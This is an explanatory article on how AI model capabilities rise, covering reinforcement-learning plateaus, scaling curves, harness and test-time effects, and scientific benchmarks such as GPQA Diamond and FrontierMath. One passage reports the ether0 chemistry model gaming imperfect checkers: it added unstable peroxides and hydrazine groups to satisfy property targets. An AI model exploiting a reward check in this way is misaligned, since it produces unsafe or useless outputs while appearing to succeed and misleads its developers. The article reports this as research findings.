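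In an early experiment, the team trained a model to find one-step syntheses without first showing it any examples, and its accuracy rose gradually from zero rather than abruptly. The thousands of different target molecules probably helped, because a model can solve the easy ones early and build on them, whereas the Manufactoria problems all required the same trick.

On tasks that required writing out a molecule or reaction, ether0 scored higher than specialised chemistry models and every general-purpose model tested, including OpenAI's o1. It also outperformed four human chemists on molecular design, although they had to work without reference books or the internet. On multiple-choice questions, it scored slightly lower than o1 (50.1% against 52.2%). The comparison shows what reinforcement learning added to a mid-sized model, but it included only models from 2025 or earlier, so it is weak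 evidence of how ether0 would rank now.

The method also needed relatively little chemical data. ether0 predicted reaction products with 70% accuracy after 46,000 training examples. The Molecular Transformer, a network built for this task, reached 64.1% with nearly 480,000 examples and stayed below 30% when the team retrained it on their own smaller set. But ether0 had the advantage of starting from a language model already trained on a lot of text, including some chemistry.

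The team expects the model to do poorly on inorganic chemistry, such as generating crystal structures, because it was trained mainly on organic molecules. Training also removed Mistral-Small's ability to follow general instructions and hold a conversation, so a test of general usefulness would show a loss even though a benchmark of chemistry tasks would show a large gain.

### How abrupt learning can produce a smooth curve

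Developers who plan large training runs want to know how much a given amount of additional reinforcement learning will improve a model. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that performance follows an S-shaped curve when they plot it against the logarithm of computation. Their formula is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the computation used and A is the ceiling that training approaches. C_mid is the computation that produces half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The next table shows an invented model that starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the halfway point after 10,000 GPU-hours.

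| GPU-hours | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1 | 24% | 33% | 40% | 47% | 56% |
| B = 3 | 20% | 24% | 40% | 56% | 60% |

At B = 3, most of the gain arrives while computation grows fourfold, so a smooth curve can still include a fairly sudden change. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that the study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. When the researchers trained one model on mathematics and programming together, each subject followed its own S-shaped curve. A larger model used a sixth as much reinforcement-learning computation as a smaller one to reach the same performance.

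These curves are weaker evidence against sudden learning than they appear. Khatri and colleagues left out the early part of each run, up to about 1,500 GPU-hours, because the fits were more stable without it. The fits would therefore miss an early plateau. They also measured average performance on problems of the same kind as the training problems.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* adds that the curve flattens only late in training, beyond what most developers can afford. Before that, a straight line on a logarithmic axis fits the gains about as well as the curve does, and both fit almost perfectly. The main test is predicting results outside the range used for fitting. These predictions were highly reliable for mathematics and for average scores up to twice the computation, but varied more for programming and planning tasks.

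An average can be smooth even if every part of it changes abruptly, as with tests of many unrelated facts. For reinforcement learning, the simple model of a stall also suggests what shape the average should have, because the training needed before take-off in that model is roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting success rate. A family of problems that starts at 0.01% therefore needs about ten times as much training to take off as one that starts at 0.1%.

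If 500 unrelated families of problems have starting success rates spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10% down to 0.0001%, each tenfold increase in training takes another 100 of them from almost never solved to usually solved. The average score rises by 20 points each time, forming a straight line when training is plotted on a logarithmic axis. If most families instead have similar starting rates, with fewer at the extremes, the average follows an S-shaped curve. One would therefore expect both published formulas from hundreds of separate threshold crossings, although gradual learning on each problem could produce them too.

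The smoothing fails if many tasks depend on the same missing skill. The six kinds of ball simulation were separate tasks, but all required code that handles collisions correctly. Their average jumped at about step 200 because the model learned this shared skill, which improved its results on several kinds together. A science benchmark could jump in the same way if most of its questions required the same skill, such as reliably checking units.

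Release schedules also create jumps on charts that plot scores by date, because a developer may train a model for weeks and release only the final version. Whether reasoning models caused a break in the overall trend is a separate statistical question.

### Why tasks without a cheap check should gain least

Reinforcement learning requires grading a very large number of attempts. The plateau in the Manufactoria experiment lasted about 450 steps of 768 attempts each, or about 345,600 programs, all of which software could test. FutureHouse paid experts $10 for each piece of ether0's reasoning they assessed. At that rate, having people grade the plateau's programs alone would cost about $3.5 million. If each attempt were a chemical synthesis that took a week in the laboratory, one chemist would need almost 15 years to complete a single step.

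A check that is easy to run but imperfect causes a different problem, which is worst when the model is weakest. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 0.1% of the time, about 91% of the rewards go to wrong answers, and training reinforces the kinds of errors the checker misses. Once the model is right half the time, only about 1% of the rewards go to wrong answers. The same error rate can therefore prevent the take-off early in training, even though it hardly matters later.

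The chemistry project ran into this repeatedly. Models satisfied a required number of oxygen atoms by adding peroxides, which are often unstable, and raised the predicted solubility of a molecule by adding hydrazine groups. The team then rejected any molecule with a ring or local arrangement of atoms that did not occur in known compounds. Even then the model used nitro groups too often, so the researchers added a bonus for answers without them. Their checks on solubility and synthesis also relied on other models' predictions, so a high score on those tasks means that the answer agreed with a predictor. Only an experiment could show whether the molecule behaves as intended.

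The multiple-choice questions in ether0's training covered properties such as scent and toxicity, for which no accurate automatic predictor exists. They were also the questions on which the model failed to beat o1. This fits the idea that tasks with reliably checkable answers gain most, but doesn't prove it, because there were also far fewer of these questions and a model can earn a reward on them by guessing.

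*Scientific Agentic Intelligence via a Science-Aware Loop* (SAIL Model Team, IQuest Research, 2026) describes a different approach to the shortage of suitable training problems. The team built SAIL, an open model for scientific research, from a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Agents built on stronger models examined the model's failures on practice tasks and identified the wrong judgement behind each one. They then used scientific papers and program code to create new tasks that train the missing skill, and repeated the process after each update.

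One of the team's examples is a simulation of a planet's orbit. The program runs without an error message, but its numerical method makes the planet's energy drift, so the orbit is wrong. A check that only tests whether the program runs would reward this mistake. The agents would instead build tasks that require the model to apply conservation of energy and notice the drift.

SAIL beat its starting model on all 13 evaluations, by very different amounts. The table shows six of them.

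| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting model | SAIL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitQA-search | Finding relevant papers | 48.0 | 85.3 | 37.3 |
| E2E-Bench Basic | Complete research workflows | 58.8 | 89.5 | 30.7 |
| CORE-Hard | Reproducing computational results | 43.2 | 67.6 | 24.4 |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Long answers based on the literature | 68.6 | 86.5 | 17.9 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 39.9 | 50.4 | 10.5 |
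| DiscoveryBench | Data analysis | 34.7 | 37.5 | 2.8 |

The pattern only partly supports the argument about checks. Finding a known paper is easy to verify, and SAIL improved greatly at it. It improved least at data analysis, where the team says scientific assumptions and the interpretation of experiments cannot easily be checked by running code. But SAIL also gained more on long written answers, which are hard to grade, than on programming, which is easy to test. Its training also included worked examples and imitation of specialist models, and the published scores do not separate their effects from those of reinforcement learning.

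Better ways to check answers could extend the gains to more tasks. Sun and colleagues suggest using theorem provers, simulations and detailed marking schemes to give partial credit in mathematics and science. Training on other tasks can also improve performance on tasks that have no check of their own. For example, small models improved on GPQA after training on mathematics alone.

The ball simulations show how far such transfer may reach. After training on the easiest level, the model solved 50% to 75% of slightly harder problems but fewer than 10% of the hardest. It solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two kinds of motion it had practised separately. Its success rate stayed near zero on special cases where the ball follows a perfectly repeating path and the solution requires a new idea.

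## How computing time, tools and software change what a model can do

A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, but its scores can still rise sharply. Users and developers can let it write more before it answers, give it many attempts, connect it to tools, or use a harness that keeps track of its work during a long task. Each of these changes can make scores plotted by date jump to a new level, or take a single task from almost never solved to usually solved.

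### Written steps

A language model does a similar amount of computation for each token, because every token passes through the same layers. If it has to answer immediately, it does no more computation for a hard sum than for an easy one. Writing out the steps adds computation because the model produces more tokens.

In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained models to write out the steps of long addition. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. The models had 2 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on numbers of up to eight digits. Models above a certain size could do these sums when they wrote out the steps, but even the largest failed without them, so the jump required both a large enough model and the written steps.

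Addition has since become a standard example of a jump caused by prompting alone. The jump depended heavily on how the prompt wrote out the steps, although it is usually attributed simply to asking models to work step by step. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (Zhou, Nova and colleagues, 2022) tested an OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, without training it further. Given three examples of sums with their answers, the model got 9.5% of sums with 19-digit answers right. Given three examples that spelled out every operation, it got 90.5% right, although no example had an answer longer than five digits. Ordinary step-by-step explanations did no better than the plain examples on sums with 19-digit answers.

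Brief notes on the carried digits worked very badly, probably because they were ambiguous. From 182 + 376, where the tens carry but the units do not, a model could infer either the correct rule or a false rule that the second pair of digits always carries. The detailed prompt ruled out the false rule. When Zhou and colleagues put the same mistake into every worked step, accuracy fell almost to zero, which suggests that the model was following the method in the prompt.

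If each digit is an independent step, the rise from 9.5% to 90.5% corresponds to per-digit accuracy rising from 88% to 99.5%. The model crossed a threshold without any training, though the researchers supplied the method.

The gain stopped at 19 digits because the model could handle only 8,000 tokens at a time. Newer models can handle far more, but the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model's written working becomes harder to use reliably as it gets longer.

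### Repeated attempts and a checker

Making many attempts helps if a reliable checker can discard the failures. Pass@k results show that extra attempts help most on problems the model already solves occasionally, and not at all on problems it never solves. As in reinforcement learning, if the checker is imperfect and the model is rarely right, many of the accepted answers are wrong, however many attempts the model makes.

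A model can also use the result of each attempt to improve the next. *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026) gave ten models a working but crude control program for each of 27 tasks and let them revise it repeatedly. Software tested each revision and kept it only if it beat the best score so far. None of the tasks is scientific. Two are the games Pong and blackjack, five involve finding a route across a map, and the other 20 involve controlling simulated objects and robots, such as landing a spacecraft or making a humanoid figure walk.

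The models made 3,643 valid attempts, and 244 of the 270 combinations of model and task improved on the starting program. In the median improving run, the first successful revision produced 90.9% of the total gain. The average share was 68.7%, and the first three successful revisions together averaged 87.6%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models almost always improve through sudden insight. However, the starting programs scored only 0.204 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the first successful revision had the most room to raise the score. In a run with only one successful revision, that revision also accounts for the whole gain by definition.

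Comparing the types of revision gives better evidence of sudden gains, and shows that large gains tended to come from a new method. Changes to a program's structure and changes to its numerical settings each succeeded in about a third of attempts, but 12.8% of structural changes produced at least a quarter of a run's total gain, compared with 2.3% of numerical ones.

Extra attempts soon yielded little improvement. Choosing the best of five runs on each task raised the average score of the model GLM-5.3 from 0.718 to 0.746, while total working time rose from 38 hours to 400. Forcing the model to continue for 30 rounds in the same conversation gave a score of 0.709, slightly lower than when it could stop earlier.

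### Tools

A tool replaces an unreliable step with a more reliable one. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the model attempted about 50 word problems involving large numbers. One copy worked out what to add and sent each addition to a second copy, whose prompt contained the detailed addition method. The share of problems solved rose from 27.4% to 55.8%.

The accuracy of the sums rose from 61.9% to 98.4%. But the first copy set up only 57.7% of the problems correctly, down from 70.6%, apparently because the special markers for calling the second copy interfered with its reasoning. Almost all the remaining errors were in the set-up, so more accurate arithmetic would fix few of them.

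Scientific tools have the same limit as search, where the model has to know which fact to look for. Code can solve an equation accurately, but the model has to choose the right equation.

### Memory during a long task

A long task can produce more text than fits in a model's context window, so the harness has to keep some of it and drop the rest. Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much this selection can matter. This benchmark tests abstract reasoning rather than science, using unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with them.

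In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. The next table gives the scores and total costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

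| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both, the gap is 35.9 points. Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 points in the Provider Adapter harness. Starting from low effort, each increase in the Standard harness added less than the one before. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this flattening as typical. Scores in the Provider Adapter harness are so close to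 100% that the test could not show any benefit from even better memory.

An earlier account from OpenAI helps explain the gap. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

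Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%. In the same harness, then, Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol rather than 92, which is still a very large gain for this benchmark.

A harness can also carry knowledge from one task to the next. Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Phronix*, describe one that turns an agent's past work into stored instructions and small programs. They tested three OpenAI models on 30 software-repair tasks, five of them from scientific packages:

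| Model | Ordinary harness | New harness, empty store | New harness, filled store |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29% | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 74% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65% | 88% | 89% |

The results with a filled store are weak evidence of how the model would perform on new problems, because the runs that filled it had covered the same 30 tasks. The comparison between the ordinary harness and the new one is also uneven, because the ordinary harness had one attempt per task and the new one had up to five. On the scientific packages, GPT-5.4 solved 40% of tasks both with the ordinary harness and with an empty store.

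### Scientific agents in different harnesses

*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 98 tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The tasks came from published experiments or experts' own projects, and the agent had to decide how to analyse raw or imperfect data. GPT-5.6 Sol marked the results against criteria written by experts. Four models ran in both Anthropic's agent harness, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex.

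| Model | Codex | Claude Code | Claude Code minus Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 40.8 | 47.4 | +6.6 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 37.6 | 32.0 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.6 | 22.1 | −15.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32.9 | 47.0 | +14.1 |

The four models averaged almost the same score in Claude Code (37.1) as in Codex (37.2), but GLM-5.3-Flash ranked second in one harness and last in the other. Seed2.1 Pro scored higher in Codex on biology and on chemistry and materials, but higher in Claude Code on physics. With only 98 tasks, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

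*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, separates these effects by dividing the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, the particular combination of the two, and repeated runs. Applied to the eight scores above, this method attributes 47% of the variation to the model, 53% to the combination, and almost none to the harness by itself. The combination's share includes any chance variation, because the eight scores have no repeated runs.

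*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports an apparently conflicting result. Across many benchmarks, it finds that the spread between models is 5.2 times as large as the spread between harnesses. Its statistical model estimates only the average effect of each harness, which helps explain the difference. A harness that helps one model and hurts another, as in SciWorkBench, would have little average effect.

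The harness's effect on model rankings also varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely rankings of the same models agree across harnesses. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce computational results from papers, but only 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.631 to 0.947 and 0.004 to 0.577, respectively.

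### Comparing two releases

A fair comparison of two models uses the same harness, tools, number of attempts and cost for both. Otherwise a change in software can hide or exaggerate the difference between them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark in one harness and 55.4% in another. That 9.5-point gap is more than twice the 2 to 4 points that papers often present as a meaningful advance.

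*Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing the same models in several harnesses, because a shared harness may suit one model better than the other. Comparing each model in its developer's own harness is reasonable for someone choosing a product, but it cannot show how much of a gain came from the new model unless someone also runs the old model in the new harness.

Equal cost leaves open which budget to use, and the answer may depend on it. Reporting the whole curve of score against cost avoids the choice, as in this invented example:

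| Cost per task | $1 | $10 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| Newer model | 45% | 55% | 58% |

At equal cost, the newer model scores 3 to 5 points higher than the older one. Comparing the older model at $1 with the newer one at $100 would show a gain of 18 points, most of it from spending more. The newer model also reaches 55% for a tenth of what the older model costs, which could matter more than the higher top score to a laboratory with thousands of tasks to run.

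## Which scientific questions models can now answer

By late 2026 the best models answered nearly every question on GPQA Diamond and nearly every problem in a collection of research-level mathematics. They did much worse on questions drawn from research projects. Reasoning models brought some of the largest gains, but some of the apparent jumps came from testers changing the questions, token limits and answer keys.

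### GPQA Diamond

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out in November 2023, against an expert baseline of 70%, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Epoch AI tested dozens of the models released in between, and the next table lists those that set a record in its tests.

| Model | Release | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
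| GPT-4 (June version) | June 2023 | 31% |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 35% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 42% |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 54% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 62% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 77% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (update) | June 2025 | 85% |
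| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87% |

The biggest gain was 15 points, from o1-mini to o1. The record rose by about 22 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at that rate it would have reached 65% in December 2024. o1 scored 12 points higher than that, about six months ahead of the trend.

Scores tend to rise fastest in the middle of the range, so part of that lead may come from the scale. Correcting for guessing and converting the scores to log-odds leaves o1 only two months ahead of the old trend and puts Grok 4 back on it. But this trend starts from GPT-4's score, which was barely above guessing. Starting from GPT-4 Turbo instead puts o1 more than six months ahead on the same scale and Grok 4 about seven, which would fit a lasting jump of roughly half a year.

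Comparing two models from the same company gives clearer evidence that reasoning training helped. DeepSeek-V3, released in late December 2024, scored 57%. DeepSeek-R1, trained from the same base model and released less than four weeks later, scored 72%. Within two months, models that answer without a long chain of reasoning closed most of this gap, with GPT-4.5 at 69% and an updated DeepSeek-V3 at 68%.

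At least one entry in Epoch AI's series is doubtful. It gives o1-preview 50%, which would make the first reasoning model a step backwards. The smaller o1-mini scored far higher, although the two models have similar scores on the ECI.

Different testers' scores for the same model also differ by as much as a typical step in the table. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to test settings. GPT-4 scored 39% in one account and 31% in the other.

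Since the end of 2025, the best scores on the benchmark have been so high that it can measure little further improvement. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, without tools and at maximum reasoning effort. The best developer-reported scores from February to April 2026 were all between 93% and 95%, according to There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, which the testing company has since archived, in September 2026 with 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. LLM Reference's *GPQA* lists 96.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from a run by Epoch AI in October, which is about six more questions than GPT-5.2 Pro answered correctly ten months earlier.

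### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Tier 4 is the hardest part, and its problems can take specialists days or weeks to solve. The first version of Tier 4 had 50 problems. Epoch AI published two as samples and kept the other 48 private.

In the test described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model can reason, run Python and use up to a million tokens. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise. A model can therefore earn the point without a proof, which makes the task easier than the research it resembles.

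| Model | Date | Tier 4 score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 2% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 19% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% | Original |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | about 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98% | Corrected |

The best score at the July 2025 launch was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Models thus crossed a threshold in several steps over 14 months, going from solving almost none of Tier 4 to solving almost all of it.

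The early gains were small enough to predict. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total. By then, all models together had solved nine problems (19%) at least once. A month later, Gemini 3 Pro reached 19% by itself.

The largest step, from 38% to 88%, coincides with a change in the questions. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final figure as 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43. Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores then rose across the board while the ranking stayed similar, so the errors had probably caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

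If no model could score on any of the 19 faulty problems, the highest possible score on the original set was 62%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would then correspond to about 61% of the sound problems, and the gain from March to June would shrink from 50 points to about 27, which is still large for three months. The faulty problems could have had a smaller effect, because some errors may not have prevented a model from scoring.

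Two smaller factors also affect the curve. In November 2025, shortly before Gemini 3 Pro's result, Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. It reran only some of the recent models. Technical failures also lowered some scores. Grok 4's run had errors on 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally marked those answers wrong.

The 98% score for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Two of the corrected problems are public, and the score corresponds to 40 of the other 41, or 97.6%. In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, the same model solved only 3% of 68 open problems, so a near-perfect score on questions with known answers doesn't imply similar success on unsolved ones.

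### FrontierScience

OpenAI built FrontierScience because models were nearing the maximum score on older science benchmarks. It has two sets of new questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and models answer both without web access.

The olympiad set contains 100 problems written by former medallists and national coaches. One problem describes how two drugs change the length of the RNA that cells make from a gene, and the solver must identify which process mainly controls the change. Each answer is a number, an expression or a short phrase, and a grading model compares it with the answer key.

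The research set contains 60 tasks written by scientists, each meant to take a researcher at least three to five hours. In one task, the model must explain how replacing certain nitrogen atoms in a dye molecule changes the molecule's electronic structure and reactivity. GPT-5 grades each answer against a ten-point list of requirements, such as explaining a particular pattern in the molecule's spectrum, and an answer needs at least seven points to count as a success.

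The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* gives the scores for individual models:

| Model | Release | Olympiad | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12% | under 1% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 66% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 71% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 77% | 25% |

Scores on the two sets changed differently over the last releases of 2025. On the research set, GPT-5 had already scored 25% in August, GPT-5.1 scored about 19%, and GPT-5.2 only matched GPT-5.

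Reasoning effort accounts for some of the differences between models. Raising GPT-5.2's effort from the lowest setting tested to the highest increased its olympiad score from 67.5% to 77.1% and its research score from 18% to 25%. But o3 did slightly worse on research tasks at high effort than at medium. GPT-5.2 ran one effort setting higher than the other reasoning models, so the table somewhat overstates its lead.

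The pass mark can also make progress on research tasks look slower at first and faster later. Suppose a model's marks have a standard deviation of two points. Raising its average mark from 4 to 5 then increases its success rate from about 7% to 16%, while raising the average from 6 to 7 increases the success rate from about 31% to 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest average points as another way to report results, which would show the early progress better.

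Research scores in 2026 are higher but hard to compare. Meta's Muse Spark reached 38% in a mode that runs several copies in parallel, according to VentureBeat, so more computation at answer time may explain part of the rise. Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*, a list of results from May 2026, shows ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro at 33.4%, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 23.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 20%, both below GPT-5.2. The test has 60 questions, so each additional success raises a score by 1.7 points.

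Results on actual olympiad exams also vary by subject. *ScienceArena* (2026) found that the strongest models earned gold-medal scores in physics, chemistry and biology. They beat the top human score on some physics and biology exams but remained well behind the best chemistry contestant on problems involving the hardest molecular structures.

### Questions taken from research projects

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE). Experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics chose research projects that interested them and divided these into recurring tasks, called scenarios. The team collected 1,125 questions in 43 scenarios, converting some from existing datasets and writing others. All the questions have answers that a program can check.

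The best scores were 71% in biology, 60% in chemistry, 75% in materials science and 60% in physics, from models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond.

Average scores for a whole subject hide large differences between tasks. In chemistry, GPT-5 scored 85% on retrosynthesis (planning how to make a molecule by working backwards from it) but 23% on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra, which show how its atoms respond to a magnetic field. A model's overall chemistry score is therefore a poor guide to whether it can help with a particular chemistry problem.

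Reasoning training clearly helped. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3.1, which shares its base model, in all four subjects and in most scenarios. The clearest case was Lipinski's rule of five, which uses a molecule's size, solubility in fat and number of hydrogen-bonding groups to predict whether the body will absorb it as a pill. R1 answered all 20 questions correctly, compared with 13 for V3.1. Applying the rule requires counting and comparing, so written steps are especially useful.

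Further reasoning added less. The next table shows GPT-5's scores at two levels of effort.

| Reasoning effort | Biology | Chemistry | Materials | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 70% | 53% | 74% | 58% |
| High | 69% | 60% | 75% | 60% |

Song and colleagues see diminishing returns here, although chemistry scores still rose seven points. New releases also brought little improvement. GPT-5 was only marginally better than o3 overall and scored more than 7.5 points lower in eight scenarios. Some of these drops may be due to chance, since many scenarios have 20 questions or fewer, where 7.5 points is less than two questions.

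GPT-5-chat performed almost the same as GPT-4o, and neither model reasons at length. Song and colleagues conclude that base models had nearly stopped improving on such tasks over about 18 months. This is consistent with the nearly flat training losses of OpenAI's base models in that period, but progress in pre-training has since sped up, so the plateau may not have lasted.

Models from different companies also made the same mistakes. In chemistry and physics, the scenario scores of GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had pairwise correlations above 0.8. On 4 of the 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous materials, all four gave the same wrong answer, so a majority vote among them would not correct these errors. Song and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on similar text. If so, one new source of data could improve several models on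 the same questions at about the same time.

The team also collected 86 questions on which the leading models did worst. Every standard model scored below 12% on them. GPT-5 Pro did clearly better and answered nine that all the others missed, but it cost about twelve times as much as GPT-5. Part of its advantage may be regression to the mean, because the team chose the questions on the basis that other models had done badly on them.

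### Good answers and good projects

Song and colleagues also evaluated models on eight complete projects. In each, a model proposed candidates such as molecules or equations, software tested them, and the model used the results to propose better ones. Models that scored high on the related questions did not always succeed on the project.

In one project the models searched 1.37 million metal complexes for the one whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found it within 100 proposals, although all the models had done poorly on questions about such complexes. The models used test results to decide which direction to search in, so they didn't need accurate predictions for each complex.

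In retrosynthesis, by contrast, models that scored well on single steps struggled to plan complete routes and did no better than older specialised software. Compounding errors would explain some decline, but the main problem was that the newer models often wrote molecules in invalid notation when planning a route. The older GPT-4o did best, ahead of GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat.

Reasoning helped in other projects. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 found the equations behind simulated physical systems faster and more accurately than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5-chat, and the language models beat a widely used program for the task. No model led in all eight projects. The team used only one search method and one style of prompt, so a different setup might change the ranking.

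### Newer models on data and evidence

SDE covers only models from 2025 and earlier, but two benchmarks with 2026 models test related skills. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models analyse scientific datasets, and sorts the questions by the kind of claim the data should support. The next table shows accuracy on questions without answer options about invented datasets, for which the team could calculate the correct results.

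| Type of question | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the data | 85.0% | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Test a claim statistically | 46.5% | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Find patterns | 34.5% | 48.3% | 53.8% |
| Predict unknown values | 23.5% | 53.8% | 34.5% |
| Estimate the effect of a cause | 40.0% | 43.5% | 52.8% |
| Explain a mechanism | 23.3% | 35.8% | 47.0% |

The 2026 models beat DeepSeek-R1 on every type, by 3.5 to 30 points. On this evidence, the newer generation had saturated only description. Shi and colleagues found that stronger models usually identified the right variables but still chose unsuitable analyses or drew conclusions that the data did not support.

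Progress was slower still in a test of medical evidence. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) has agents research a health question and compares their conclusions with those of published expert reviews. The F1 score is high only if an agent states most of the experts' findings and adds few unsupported ones. The best score at the benchmark's release was 0.337, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411. The other six new models scored between 0.299 and 0.324, below the earlier record. The later evaluation included newer reviews, so its scores are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

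### How closely the rises follow reasoning models

If reasoning models caused one general jump, scores on different benchmarks should have broken upwards at about the same time. The best available scores fit this only partly:

| Benchmark | Before reasoning models | o1, December 2024 | End of 2025 | Best in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 54% | 77% | 93% | 96% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 2% | 9% | 40% | about 87% (corrected) |
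| FrontierMath Tier 4 | not yet available | not tested | 19% | 98% (corrected) |

GPQA Diamond provides the best evidence for a one-time jump at that time, although scores on it had already risen by 23 points in the year before. On the easier FrontierMath tiers, models without reasoning training scored almost nothing, and o1 scored 9%. Scores then rose with later releases, to 19% for o4-mini, 25% for GPT-5, 38% for Gemini 3 Pro and 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

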